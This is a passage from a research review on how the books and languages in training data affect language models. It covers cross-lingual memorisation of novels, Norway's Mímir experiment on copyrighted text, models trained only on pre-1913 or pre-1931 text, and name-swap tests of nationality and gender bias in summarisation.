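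Much of this recognition depends on names, though. When the researchers hid the character's name, average accuracy on the machine translations fell from 36.5% to 6.7%. Someone who can't read Tahitian could still guess *Alice in Wonderland* from the name Alice. Shuffling all the words in the machine-translated passages lowered accuracy by only 3 to 8 points, so the models did not need to follow the sentences.

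The alphabet may matter for the same reason. OLMo, whose developers reportedly trained it only on English, still named the book more than 22% of the time in each of the five languages that use the Latin alphabet. The exception is Maithili, which uses Devanagari, so English names are written in different characters. Maithili was also GPT-4o's worst language at 66.5%, compared with 76.9% for Sesotho.

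Names can't explain everything, because GPT-4o also filled in 6.3% of the hidden names in the machine translations, and 10.5% in Maithili. Some knowledge of the scenes themselves must therefore carry over. Srivastava and colleagues regard their results as a lower bound, since translation errors make the passages harder to recognise. But machine translation may also stay closer to the English wording than a human translator would, which would make the passages easier to recognise.

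Knowledge may also pass more readily between some languages than others. *Shared Path* (2025), which covers more than 95 languages, reports that memorisation is linked between similar languages and that the amount of training text doesn't fully explain how much a model memorises in each language.

Counting a collection's books by language can therefore understate the reach of English literature. A model could draw on an English novel when someone writes to it in Yoruba, even if no Yoruba translation exists. The same process might help other literatures, because a model that learned a Turkish novel in Turkish could perhaps discuss it in English.

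*OWL* can't show whether this happens, since all 20 of its novels were first written in English. The drop from 63.8% to 47.2% is between versions of English novels, so it doesn't compare English literature with Spanish or Turkish literature. In the project's code repository, Srivastava and colleagues list the reverse case, with originals in languages such as Turkish and Spanish, as a follow-up question.

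### Stories first written in Urdu

Adeeba, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual in Name Only?*, come closer to testing another literature, and they use newer models. In November 2025 they asked GPT-5.1, Qwen-3-Max and DeepSeek-3.1 to write Urdu stories, set in Pakistan, from 31 titles. Some came from fables, English classics or well-known Urdu stories, and the team made up six more.

For 12 of the titles, another model compared each new story with the original of the same name. Six of the 12 stories with fable titles were faithful retellings, and all three models reproduced the plot of "The Tortoise and the Hare" completely. Only one of the nine with titles from English classics was a faithful retelling, but others kept the original's theme. The 15 with Urdu titles shared almost nothing with the original plots. Ismat Chughtai's "The Quilt" (1942) is about hidden lesbian desire, but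 Qwen's story was about an actual quilt and used the word 35 times.

Adeeba and colleagues conclude that the Urdu classics are missing from the models' training data, but their test is too indirect to establish that. The prompt gave only a title and didn't say that the story already existed. A Pakistani novelist asked to write "The Quilt" might well invent a new story about a quilt, while "The Tortoise and the Hare" almost certainly refers to the fable. Vague titles are probably not the whole explanation, since "The Story of an Hour" is just as vague and DeepSeek reproduced most of the plot of Kate Chopin's story. Asking the models to summarise "The Quilt" by Ismat Chughtai would be a more direct test.

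In the study, when the same models wrote in English from seven English titles, 8 of the 21 stories were faithful retellings, compared with 1 of 9 in Urdu. These small samples suggest that a model may recall an English story less readily when writing in Urdu. Recognising a passage, as in *OWL*, is easier than retelling a plot.

### Whether memory raises test scores

If models remember famous English books better than others, tests that use those books may overstate how well the models read. This clearly happens when the answer is a fact about the book. Chang and colleagues gave GPT-4 a 250-word passage from each book and asked when the book was first published. Its average error was 0.6 years for the 10% of books it remembered best and 14.5 years for the 10% it remembered worst. GPT-4 probably recognised the famous books and recalled their dates.

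The team also asked how much time passes within the passage, which a model has to work out mainly from the text. GPT-4 did better on the tenth of books it remembered best than on the tenth it remembered least, but the difference could have been chance, and it nearly disappeared when the team compared the top and bottom fifths.

Models can write passable summaries of famous books without being given the text. Coronado-Blázquez (2025), in *Evaluating book summaries from internal knowledge in Large Language Models*, had six models summarise 50 well-known books from memory and compared the results with SparkNotes. ROUGE-1 was around 0.5, and BERTScore, which compares meanings rather than exact words, was close to 0.9.

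Those scores made the summaries look better than they were. When the six models graded them from 1 to 10, most books averaged between 6 and 7. DeepSeek-R1's summary of *The Man in the High Castle* included an inventor with a time machine, who isn't in the novel. Any two long English summaries share many common words, so even a summary of the wrong book would get some of that ROUGE score. But BookSum also uses SparkNotes for some of its reference summaries, so a model could probably get a fair part of its score there from memory.

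Giving a model the text usually improves the summary. In *Large Language Models and Book Summarization*, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each summarised 25 famous books five times from memory and five times from the full text. Both models then judged every pairing. Summaries written from the text won on average, whichever model wrote or judged them.

Gemini's summaries of *Hamlet* and *The Divine Comedy* were exceptions, with those written from memory beating those written from the text by 19 to 25 points on a scale that ends at 25. Summaries from memory also did well for *Ulysses* and *The Count of Monte Cristo*. This is partly because Gemini sometimes left its text-based summary of *The Divine Comedy* unfinished. The judges were also asked which summary was more complete, so an invented event could count in a summary's favour.

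This experiment shows that the text helps, but it can't measure how much memory contributes once a model has the text. The researchers told the models to ignore their prior knowledge of the book, but it is hard to check whether they did.

In *Beyond Math*, Jiang and Ferraro (2024) instead tried to stop models from relying on memory by replacing characters' names with names from another culture, such as Chinese names for English ones. On summaries of TV episodes, GPT-4o's ROUGE score fell from 37.5 to 28.7 and DeepSeek V3's from 35.6 to 19.3. GPT-4o's accuracy at identifying who was speaking fell even more, from 78.2% to 32.0%. People did about equally well with either set of names.

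Jiang and Ferraro attribute the drop to lost memory. But the models may also handle Chinese names worse than English ones, which would itself be a cultural bias. The human check can't distinguish between these explanations, because it shows only that the questions still make sense.

Other tests found little effect of memory. Cerisara and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3 work out who speaks each line of dialogue in 28 English novels. The model did far better than earlier systems, and memorisation of the books did not explain the improvement. *CLIPPER* (2025) gave models only a book's title and author and asked them to check claims about it. All the models scored below the 25% expected from guessing, and much lower than when they had the book's text.

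Memory was more useful in *NS-ST-GraphRAG* (2026), where a model answered 44.1% of questions about literature correctly without the text. These results don't necessarily conflict, since a model may remember the main plot of a novel and still be unable to check a detail. Summaries mostly cover the main plot, so summary tests are probably among the more vulnerable to memorisation.

This could easily create a false cultural gap. Suppose a model gets 90% of its statements right when it summarises *Pride and Prejudice*, and 80% for both an obscure English novel and an Urdu one. Comparing Austen with the Urdu novel would show a gap of 10 points, although the model summarises unfamiliar books equally well in both languages. Users would still get a worse summary of the Urdu novel than of Austen's, but the remedy might be to train the model on more writing about Urdu novels, since its Urdu would already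 be as good as its English.

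## Experiments that change the books a model is trained on

Memory probes can suggest that a model came across a particular novel, but not how the model would differ if it hadn't. To find that out, researchers have to train two models in the same way and change only the text. Suppose both models have the same design and tokeniser and go through the same amount of text, but only one gets Norwegian novels. Any difference between their answers then comes from the novels, from whatever the other model read in their place, or from chance. (Training starts from random settings, so even two runs on identical text produce slightly different models.)

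Only experiments that change the books a model is trained on can isolate the effect of books, but they require a lot of computing. The most detailed of these, Norway's Mímir project, took 270,000 hours of processor time.

### The Mímir experiment

Norwegian publishers' organisations wanted compensation if developers trained models on their material, so the government asked the National Library for evidence of what that material was worth. De la Rosa and colleagues trained 17 models with 7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) each:

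1. They trained two models from scratch. One got a "base" collection of 40.1 billion words, including web pages, computer code, Wikipedia and out-of-copyright books. The other got an "extended" collection of 82.1 billion words, which also had the copyrighted books and newspapers.
2. They trained two more on the same collections, but started from Mistral 7B, a finished model that had probably learned mainly from English.
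3. They made nine copies of the from-scratch base model and trained each for another 10,000 steps, or about 42 billion tokens, on a different part of the copyrighted text. Six copies got books, newspapers, fiction, nonfiction, Norwegian originals or translations, and three got combinations of books and newspapers.
4. They fine-tuned the first four models on nearly 5,000 instructions.

The team then tested the models on 28 tasks, grouped into nine skills. Each skill has a score out of 100, and the total is the sum of the nine scores.

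Of the two models trained from scratch, the extended one scored 441.8, 6.7% higher than the base one's 414.0. Copyrighted text can't account for all of this gain, because the team also added more foreign text and code to keep the mix of languages constant. Over a third of the extra words came from such sources, including about a billion words of old books from Project Gutenberg.

For the models that started from Mistral, the gain was only 2.7 points, from 480.3 to 483.0. Mistral may already have been trained on similar text, or it may have had so much training that more made little difference. The gain from Norwegian books and newspapers was about ten times smaller for a model already trained on a great deal of English, which is the kind of model most developers start from when adapting one to a smaller language.

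### Norwegian originals and translations

The table compares the base model with four of the nine copies.

| Skill | Base | Plus originals | Plus nonfiction | Plus translations | Plus fiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment analysis | 69.5 | 75.5 | 76.3 | 72.2 | 74.2 |
| Fairness and truthfulness | 53.5 | 55.4 | 56.5 | 48.2 | 48.0 |
| Reading comprehension | 38.0 | 32.9 | 31.8 | 34.5 | 33.7 |
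| World knowledge | 41.1 | 41.6 | 41.1 | 41.0 | 39.7 |
| Commonsense reasoning | 39.9 | 41.1 | 40.7 | 43.3 | 41.4 |
| Norwegian language | 38.3 | 53.0 | 52.5 | 43.6 | 41.2 |
| Summarisation | 32.5 | 28.7 | 29.5 | 27.5 | 28.4 |
| Translation | 41.6 | 38.9 | 38.9 | 37.0 | 37.3 |
| Variation and readability | 59.7 | 60.8 | 60.1 | 62.2 | 64.3 |
| Total | 414.0 | 427.9 | 427.4 | 409.5 | 408.2 |

The model trained with added books originally written in Norwegian scored 18 points higher than the one trained with added translations. About half of that gap comes from the Norwegian language category, which covers grammar, commas, error correction and idioms. De la Rosa and colleagues write that fiction was the only addition that lowered the total score, by 1.4%, but by their own figures translations also lowered it, by 1.1%.

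The scores for originals resemble those for nonfiction, and the scores for translations resemble those for fiction, probably because most of the originals are nonfiction and many of the translations are novels. The average lengths fit this explanation, at about 34,000 words for both originals and nonfiction, 45,000 for fiction and 49,000 for translations. Much of the 18-point gap may therefore have nothing to do with translation. Comparing original Norwegian novels with translated novels would have settled this, but the team did not split the books by both genre and whether they were translated.

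The originals also contain 2.8 times as many words as the translations. Both copies trained for 10,000 steps, so the copy trained on translations went through each book almost three times as often and had less variety to learn from. The two groups of books may also differ in age, which matters because several 20th-century reforms changed Norwegian spelling. The base model did not get another 10,000 steps on its old text, so comparing it with the nine copies mixes the effect of new books with the effect of more training.

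Originals lead translations by 7 points on fairness and truthfulness, the skill closest to cultural bias. The score combines a test of bias about race, religion, gender and other traits with a test of common misconceptions, so a model could lose points by repeating more misconceptions without being more prejudiced. Norwegian newspapers also lowered the score to 48.0, about the same as translations, although Norwegian journalists presumably wrote most of the articles. The extended collection lowered the score of the model trained from scratch and raised that of the one based on Mistral. With one training run per collection, these differences could well be due to chance.

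Original books led translations by only 0.6 points in world knowledge, even though that category includes quiz questions from the Norwegian broadcaster NRK. In commonsense reasoning, the model trained with translations scored highest of those trained from scratch. The team adapted that test from an English one, so translated books might have helped by teaching everyday assumptions from English-speaking countries. This is only a guess, because the lead over originals is just 2.3 points and many of the translations may have come from other languages.

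On summarisation, the extended model scored 41.0 against 32.5 for the base model, a gain of 26%, but all nine copies scored below the base model. The books may have helped only in combination with the other text, or the copies may have lost some of the skill while training on one kind of writing. Fine-tuning on instructions reduced the extended model's lead to 1.3 points. All of these scores are for summaries of news articles, so the experiment doesn't show the effect on summaries of books.

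None of the 28 tasks involves writing a story or following the plot of a novel, which is where fiction would be most likely to help. Fiction did most improve variation and readability, a score for varied vocabulary, sentence length and the share of long words. De la Rosa and colleagues call for tests of creative writing and plot understanding. They aren't releasing the models trained on copyrighted text, so outsiders can't run such tests on them or compare the models' values with those of Norwegians.

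### Machine-translated text

Machine translation avoids some of the problems with the Norwegian comparison because researchers can choose the source language and produce as much text as they want. Velasco and Roque (2025), in *Scaling, Simplification, and Adaptation*, trained some small models on text written in Indonesian or Tamil, and others on English text machine-translated into those languages. They used three model sizes, from 124 million to 774 million parameters, and fine-tuned all the models on the same tasks.

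The models trained on translations did about as well as those trained on native text, and often better, at judging sentiment and at deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They did worse at detecting toxic language, which was tested only in Indonesian. On that task, the largest model trained on native text scored 54.7, compared with 45.2 for the one trained on translations. Further training on a billion tokens of native Indonesian raised the latter's score to 48.3, closing a third of the gap. The same training closed about 60% of the gap for the medium-sized model.

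Velasco and Roque suggest that toxicity depends on cultural nuance. This is plausible, since what counts as an insult differs between countries and a translation program may soften slang. However, the Indonesian models had 4.3 billion tokens of native text and 2.9 billion of translations, and the two sets covered different topics, so the native text may have contained more insults.

Kunz (2026), in *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning*, tested the opposite direction, which is closer to the case of the foreign novels in BookSum. She trained some small English models on web pages machine-translated from 24 languages, and others on pages written in English. All the models trained on translations were worse at predicting native English text than those trained on native English. Trained on up to a gigabyte of text each, they scored between 62.8% and 74.4% on grammar, compared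 with 75.4% for a gigabyte of native English. The lowest score was for Upper Sorbian, a small language with far less than a gigabyte of text available.

The source language also left traces. Models predicted each other's training text better when that text had been translated from similar languages, so English translated from Czech, for example, differs systematically from English translated from Tamil. This fits Toury's law of interference, although human translators of novels probably leave fewer traces than a program does. Kunz tested grammar and prediction, so her results don't show whether a model also picks up Czech or Tamil attitudes.

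### Adding a second language

Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *Double Trouble*, came closer to testing attitudes. They trained 40 small models that all learned English. Some also learned one of eight other languages, including Chinese, Persian and German. The researchers then compared what English concepts were associated with in the models:

1. They chose 50 contrasts, such as individual and collective, or red and white.
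2. They used 3,000 common English words to line up the internal representations of two models, much as one might rotate two maps until the cities match.
3. They located each of 1,000 other concepts along every contrast in both models. "Wedding dress", for example, might be nearer to white in one and nearer to red in the other.
4. They averaged the distances between the two positions and subtracted the average for pairs of English-only models that differed only in their random starting settings.

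If a bilingual and an English-only model differed by 0.50 on average, and two English-only models differed by 0.30, the result would be 0.20. A result above zero means the second language moved the concepts by more than chance usually does.

The result was above zero in all 32 comparisons (eight languages under four conditions). Both models received the same amount of English in some conditions and the same amount of training in others, so neither factor alone can explain the result. In some cases, two languages moved the same English concept in opposite directions.

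This is good evidence that text in one language can change how a model represents concepts in another. In principle, Norwegian or Bengali books could affect a model's answers in English. But Mukherjee and colleagues warn against treating the contrasts as scores for a culture, and a shift inside a model may never affect what it writes. The experiment also can't separate the effect of a language from the effect of its content. Chinese text may have shifted the model's representation of "wedding dress" because of features of the language or because it describes more red dresses. Training one model on Chinese documents and another on English translations of the same documents would help distinguish these explanations.

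### Models trained only on old text

A few teams have removed everything modern from the training text. TypewriterLM has 7.24 billion parameters and learned from 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913, nearly all of it from Harvard's books. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team tried to keep later influences out. They built a new tokeniser from the old text and taught the model to follow instructions using only answers made from the words of old documents, plus a short list of words like "the" and "thou".

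They then measured how well the model predicted descriptions of 2,344 historical events. Its predictions got worse for events from around 1913 onwards, while Llama 3.1, a modern model, predicted recent events about as well as old ones. A few later facts had leaked in, including the Civil Rights Act of 1964, because the library had dated some journals by their first issue.

Another test used ordinary scenes to show the effect of period. A model reads the start of a scene and picks the most plausible of four endings. Luo and colleagues kept only scenes that needed no modern knowledge, then had Anthropic's Claude rewrite about 2,000 of them as if they took place before 1800, so that baking cookies became baking biscuits at the hearth.

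| Model | Modern wording | Rewritten in an old setting |
|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 36.2% | 40.0% |
| GPT-2 XL (2019) | 48.2% | 41.2% |
| Qwen3-4B (2025) | 66.2% | 54.0% |

The old-text model improved and the modern ones got worse, although the scenes were much the same. By analogy, a model trained mostly on English novels might follow a plot less well when its customs and phrasing come from elsewhere, even if the model knows the language. But Qwen, which had far more training text, still beat TypewriterLM on the old scenes. A large general collection can therefore help a model more than a small one that matches the test exactly.

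talkie-1930 is larger, with 13 billion parameters and 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. Its sources include newspapers, patents and court cases as well as books. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, compared it with a "modern twin", which had the same design and the same amount of computation but learned from web pages. talkie was similar in basic language understanding and arithmetic and worse on general knowledge. Leaving out questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap between the two models.

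The makers blame part of the remaining gap on scanning errors, and they tested the effect of such errors. Models trained on raw OCR text learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%. OCR quality can therefore greatly affect a model's abilities, which makes the poor OCR for many scripts more worrying, though this experiment involved only English.

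Levine and colleagues warn that talkie reflects "the culture and values of the texts it was trained on" and may offend users. This is reasonable to expect, but their report doesn't measure the model's values. The old texts are also not the only influence on talkie. The researchers used Claude to judge its answers during later training, and an earlier version wrote in listicles after this process.

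*Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which describes models trained only on Polish text from before 1918, gives more direct evidence of inherited prejudice. Given the period phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia", the smaller model wrote about a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness, a stock figure of the time. The larger model imitated a demographic report and made up contradictory population figures. Given a neutral opening about news from Warsaw, the larger model produced a birth notice. The hostile text shows what the models can write when a prompt raises the subject, which is weaker evidence of prejudice than hostile answers to unrelated questions would be. It also shows that old text in other languages carries prejudices, so replacing Victorian English books with Polish ones of the same age wouldn't necessarily make a model fairer.

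These projects are an extreme case because all their training text comes from the chosen period. The whole Harvard collection would make up less than 2% of an ordinary model's training text, and the rest could easily outweigh the views in it. The projects also change the date of the text much more than its culture. Luo and colleagues describe TypewriterLM as having "one possible 1913 worldview", drawn from a corpus of mostly American and British publications, and English readers in Lagos or Calcutta at the time might not have recognised that worldview.

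Even a strict collection doesn't fully determine how a model writes. *Chronologic* (2026) tested whether models could imitate the style of a particular decade and found talkie only modestly good at it. Talkie's training text covers a century and probably contains more from the later decades, so it tends to sound too modern for the 19th century. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) had better results with GPT-1914, a much smaller model trained only on books from 1880 to 1914. GPT-1914 reproduced the style of its period far better than a modern model did, though its text was less coherent.

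### What local books can repair

Adding local text most clearly improves a model's command of the language. In Mímir, original Norwegian books raised the Norwegian language score from 38.3 to 53.0. Newspapers raised it more, to 58.2, so books aren't always the best source.

For regional expressions, though, literature seems to matter a lot. In *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, Khan, Khoury and Kosseim (2026) gave nine existing models further training on French from Québec. Each run used 30 million tokens, which is very little by pretraining standards. In one test, the models had to pick the meaning of a Québec expression from ten options.

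CroissantLLM, a small French and English model, initially scored 27.5%, then 33.7% after training on a mixture of literature, Wikipedia, news, forums and speech. The researchers then removed one source at a time and used more of the others to keep the total the same. Without the literature, the score was 28.3%, so most of the gain was lost. Without the Wikipedia articles, which had twice as much text as the literature, it was 33.8%. Doubling the amount of mixed text also made almost no difference.

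Khan and colleagues suspect that the out-of-copyright literature contains traditional expressions that modern sources rarely use. A test of current Montréal slang might turn out differently. The result is still encouraging for small languages and varieties, because a few hundred well-chosen books may help a model more than a large amount of general text.

Books may also supply rare words. In *PashtoCorp* (2026), a collection of text in Pashto, digitised books and government reports make up 0.6% of the documents but contain 35% of the distinct words in the collection. Some of those words could be scanning errors, since a computer counts a misspelled word as a new one.

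These benefits are easy to miss if one measures only how well a model predicts text. *Stacked from One* (2026) reports that leaving out Books3 made predictions worse, which suggests that books help. But in the Québec experiment, CroissantLLM predicted Québec text best after training without literature, the same condition that gave one of its lowest scores on expressions. Literature is harder to predict, so a model can look better on this measure because it was not trained on the difficult vocabulary.

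CroissantLLM learned the most expressions when its extra training used only literature, Wikipedia and news, but its score on a short French reading test fell from 56.2% to 37.7%. Replacing half of the Québec text in the half-formal, half-informal mixture with standard French brought the score back up to 50.1% and preserved the gain in expressions.

Training on the Québec text did not help the stronger models. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B, which had the highest scores on expressions before this training, scored 1.4 and 2.2 points lower after it. Khan and colleagues used a form of training that changes a model only slightly, and they caution that it may underestimate what local text could do for larger models. For understanding Québec expressions alone, the best choice in their study was still the strongest model with no extra training.

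## Tests that change names and nationalities in summarisation

Changing one detail in the text a model reads is much cheaper than retraining the model on different books. In a name-swap test, researchers replace a person's name with one from another country, leave the rest of the text unchanged and compare the summaries. If a biography says a runner is French but the summary calls him Japanese after he is given a Japanese name, the model has inferred his nationality from the name instead of using the one stated in the text.

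The error rate is the share of all summaries that give the nationality suggested by the new name instead of the one in the text. In an invented example, a model summarises 200 biographies of French people after researchers have given them Japanese names. It calls 120 of them French and 30 Japanese, and mentions no nationality for the other 50, so the error rate is 30 ÷ 200 = 15%. With German names, it calls 10 of the 200 German, so the rate is 5%, a third of the rate with Japanese names.

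Suppose a second model calls six of the people with Japanese names Japanese, calls four French, and mentions no nationality for the other 190. Its rate is 3%, although six of the ten nationalities it gives are wrong. A low rate can mean that a model follows the text, or just that it rarely mentions nationality.

### Wrong nationalities in biographies

Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *When Do Pre-Training Biases Propagate to Downstream Tasks?*, used the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia biographies of more than 9,000 people of 15 nationalities. For each pair of countries, they put names from one country into 400 biographies of people from the other. They tested two pretrained models, BART and PEGASUS, fine-tuned on XSum, a set of BBC news articles with very short summaries.

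One text in the study describes Jung Lee as a well-known French writer from Paris. BART's summary called him "one of South Korea's best-known writers".

| Region of the inserted name | BART | PEGASUS |
|---|---|---|
| Asia | 27.10% | 4.57% |
| Europe | 13.08% | 1.37% |
| Africa | 3.66% | 1.60% |
| The Americas | 2.83% | 0.62% |

BART's averages seem to include pairs in which both countries are the same, which count as zero. Without them, its rate for Asian names is about 29%. PEGASUS made fewer errors, probably because it copies more. On average, it takes about eight words in a row from the text, compared with two for BART.

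The error rate depends on the biography as well as the name. BART gave the wrong nationality for 5% of French names in American biographies and 51% of those in Japanese ones. It never called anyone Tanzanian because of a Tanzanian name, but this may only mean that it didn't recognise the names. The measure counts only errors that match the nationality of the inserted name, so calling one of these people Kenyan would not have counted.

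Many of the inserted names belonged to well-known people, so BART might have been recalling facts about them. To check this, the researchers repeated the test with names from outside Wikipedia. The rates for German and French names fell to 4% and 2%, from about 12% and 18% when averaged over the other countries' biographies. The Japanese rate fell from about 33% to 19%, while the Chinese rate rose from about 16% to 26%. Memory of famous people therefore probably explains many of the errors for European names, but it can't explain why the Asian rates stayed so much higher. (The Vietnamese rates are identical in both tests for every country, so the second test probably reused the same names.)

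### Tracing the errors to the pretrained model

Ladhak and colleagues then tested the pretrained models directly. They gave each model a sentence about a person's citizenship with the country's name hidden, and checked which country it assigned the highest probability. BART predicted the expected country for 92% of Vietnamese names and 89% of Japanese ones, but for only 14% of names from the Americas. Across the 15 countries, this accuracy had a rank correlation of about 0.8 with the error rate in summaries for both models.

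Guessing that someone with a Vietnamese name is Vietnamese is reasonable when there is no other information, but it is an error when the text gives another nationality. Ladhak and colleagues suggest that the training text may stereotype Asian people, but also that Vietnamese and Japanese are each closely tied to one country, while Swahili is spoken in several. The results are good evidence of inherited bias, but they don't show that English books caused it, because the study did not examine which training texts produced these links.

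BART made fewer errors when fine-tuned on articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, or from the New York Times, than when fine-tuned on XSum. But the nationalities that caused the most errors were much the same, and the correlations with the pretrained model's guesses were even higher, at 0.91 and 0.94.

The training method also mattered. Training only an adapter, a small added component, cut BART's overall error rate from 12.87% to 6.71%. Its score on ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words shared with the reference, fell only from 36.38 to 35.11. Training only the last layer cut the error rate to 4.55%, but ROUGE-L fell to 32.63 and the summaries copied more. Asian names caused the most errors with every method, followed by European ones. The researchers say the distribution of errors stayed the same, but last-layer training cut the rate by 77% for European names and only 57%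 for Asian ones, so the relative gap grew.

### Adversarial training

Gupta, Varimalla and colleagues (2025), in *AdvSumm*, tried to make summarisers less sensitive to details such as names. A summariser first turns the text into an embedding. During fine-tuning, their method changes the numbers in it slightly, in whichever direction makes the correct summary hardest to produce:

new embedding = old embedding + ε × sign of the gradient

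The gradient shows how changing each number would affect the model's error, and ε sets the size of the change. The model then learns to write the same reference summary from the altered numbers. The method doesn't need a list of names or nationalities.

| Model | Errors, Asian names | Errors, all names | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 13.41% | 5.61% | 43.45 |
| BART, with paraphrased training texts added | 8.69% | 3.96% | 41.91 |
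| BART, adversarial training | 4.42% | 1.76% | 40.02 |
| Flan-T5 | 2.39% | 0.76% | 39.99 |
| Flan-T5, adversarial training | 2.33% | 0.72% | 37.86 |

Adversarial training removed about two thirds of BART's errors but lowered its ROUGE-1 score by 3.4 points. Even without adversarial training, Flan-T5 made fewer errors than the adversarially trained BART, with almost the same ROUGE-1 score. Gupta and colleagues suspect that Flan-T5 benefits from earlier training on instructions for many tasks.

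Gupta and colleagues found an error rate of 13.41% for BART on Asian names, about half the 27.10% that Ladhak and colleagues found, although both teams tested versions fine-tuned on XSum and used the same set of biographies. Gupta and colleagues say they counted any wrong nationality, which should make their rate higher, if anything. Differences in training or generation settings may explain the gap. Whatever the cause, a single error rate is a poor guide to how biased a model is.

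### Who gets into a summary

A summary can also be biased in whom it leaves out. Steen and Markert (2023) tested this in *Bias in News Summarization*, using 683 English news articles. They made 20 versions of each, changing first names, titles and pronouns so that half of the people were men and half were women. Seven models (two kinds each of BART and PEGASUS, and three sizes of Llama 2) summarised the 13,660 versions.

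Their inclusion score compares the odds that a man and a woman in the article will appear in the summary. Zero means equal odds. All seven models scored between 0.00 and 0.04, and 0.04 corresponds to a chance of about 51% for one gender and 50% for the other. The test could detect bias, since one Llama model scored 0.71 when the researchers told it to focus on women. In a similar test with names common among Black and white Americans, only the BART model trained on XSum showed a clear difference. It scored 0.17 in favour of the Black-associated names, equivalent to about 54% against 50%.

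The models' hallucinations were much more lopsided. Of the invented people whose gender the researchers could identify, between 81% and 94% were men. Some were politicians from the period of the articles, such as Mikhail Gorbachev. BART also wrote "first woman" or "first female" 23 times in its XSum-style summaries, for example about a woman's appointment as an executive, but "first man" only once. These are few cases among thousands of summaries, but the articles did not support the claims.

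This fits the nationality tests, where the bias also appeared as invented facts. Models might still choose characters unfairly when summarising a novel. News articles usually put the important people near the beginning, which makes choosing whom to include easy, and Steen and Markert warn that harder texts might produce more bias.

### Whether bias passes from pretraining to tasks

Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, reached a different conclusion about inherited bias. They fine-tuned the pretrained model RoBERTa to identify people's occupations from online biographies and to detect toxic comments. Before fine-tuning, they changed the model by adding random noise, removing gender associations or replacing its learned settings with random ones.

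These changes had little effect on the final bias in most cases. Even after the team removed gender associations, the model was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon from a biography with "he" as from one with "she". The fine-tuning data explained the differences better than the pretrained model's bias did. A 10% rise in the share of "she" biographies for an occupation was associated with a 6.5% rise in the model's relative accuracy on them, while a large reduction in the pretrained model's bias was associated with a change of only 0.5%.

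Part of the disagreement comes from differences between the tasks. An occupation classifier can only choose from 28 labels, which it learned from hundreds of thousands of biographies. A summariser can name any country, so it has more room to add details from pretraining. Steed and colleagues warn that their results may not apply beyond classification.

The methods also differ. Steed and colleagues also found a correlation between bias before and after fine-tuning, at 0.43 for occupations and 0.59 for toxicity, but they then changed the pretrained model and found that most of the final bias remained. Ladhak and colleagues did not run that experiment. English-language news probably links Korean names with Korea just as pretraining text does, so BART could have learned some of the association during fine-tuning. Similar results with three news datasets make this less likely, but all three could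 contain the same association.

Pretraining still mattered in the classification study. When Steed and colleagues deleted every comment containing "gay" from the fine-tuning data, the pretrained model still treated the word as toxic, while a model without pretraining did not. Rebalancing the fine-tuning data also did little to change a pretrained model.

Steen and Markert's summarisers added people who were not in the source articles. Models fine-tuned on CNN articles added CNN contributors and those fine-tuned on BBC articles added BBC contributors, a pattern that must come largely from fine-tuning. Llama 2, which had no such news training, mostly added politicians from its pretraining data. Pretraining therefore probably supplies many of the associations, while fine-tuning adds others and strongly affects how often they appear in the output.

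Most people now give a model instructions instead of fine-tuning it. *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt-Adapted Language Models* (2024) lists six earlier studies that found no correlation between bias before and after fine-tuning, but finds a strong correlation when researchers only prompt the model. The correlation persisted when the prompt included an instruction to be fair. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) reports correlations of at least 0.94 for gender when models work out whom a pronoun refers to, and at least 0.69 for religion in question answering. Prompting leaves the model itself unchanged, so some correlation is to be expected, but neither study tested summaries.

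### Decisions and summaries in English and Dutch

A model can show bias in one task and little in another. Huijzer and Chen (2025), in *Discrimination by LLMs*, tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o on 70 short requests, such as applications for a loan or a visa. They varied the applicant's age, gender and background (Dutch, Turkish, Moroccan, Mexican, European-American or African-American), stating the background and gender directly or implying them with a name. Combining these variations with different instructions in English and Dutch produced 151,200 decision prompts and 176,400 summarisation prompts.

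Both models favoured women, younger people and African-Americans in decisions, especially when the text stated these details. The largest background gap was in GPT-4o's Dutch answers, where the probability of a "yes" was 19.48 points higher for African-American applicants than for European-American ones. That figure covers only the ten requests where the answer wasn't nearly certain; across all 70, the gap was 3.70 points.

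The researchers removed words from the summaries that revealed the person's background, gender or age, then asked the model to decide again using the edited versions. They also compared the summaries' length, sentiment and ROUGE scores. Only one of 64 comparisons between groups was statistically significant, fewer than the three or so expected by chance. The models seem to have selected and phrased the arguments in much the same way for everyone.

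However, this method would miss the main error that Ladhak and colleagues found. If a summary called a French applicant Korean, the software would probably delete "Korean" before scoring the summary. The requests also averaged only 120 words, so there was little to leave out. The result is reassuring about tone and selection in short texts, but it is almost no evidence about invented nationalities.

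### Rewriting Indian, Singaporean and Nigerian English

A model can also keep the facts and remove the features that show where a writer comes from. In *When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?*, Navneet, Chandra and Zhang (2026) studied this using emails, news and social media posts, with 951 texts in Indian, Singaporean and Nigerian English and 539 in American English. Five open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters rewrote each text under three instructions, producing 22,350 versions.

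The researchers searched the results for 108 expressions they considered typical of the three varieties. For example, "Kindly do the needful & revert back at the earliest" became "Please complete the task & respond promptly". When asked to make a text more professional and grammatically correct, the models removed 53.1% of these expressions. Expressions of politeness and social position disappeared most often (71.5%), followed by grammatical features (56.3%) and vocabulary (37.1%).

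The paper's headline figure is much lower, at 10.26%. It is an average over texts and all three instructions, and it probably counts texts without the expressions as having lost nothing. Many texts must have had none, since there were only 624 expressions in 1,490 texts. The 53.1% figure is therefore a better guide to what happens to an expression when it occurs.

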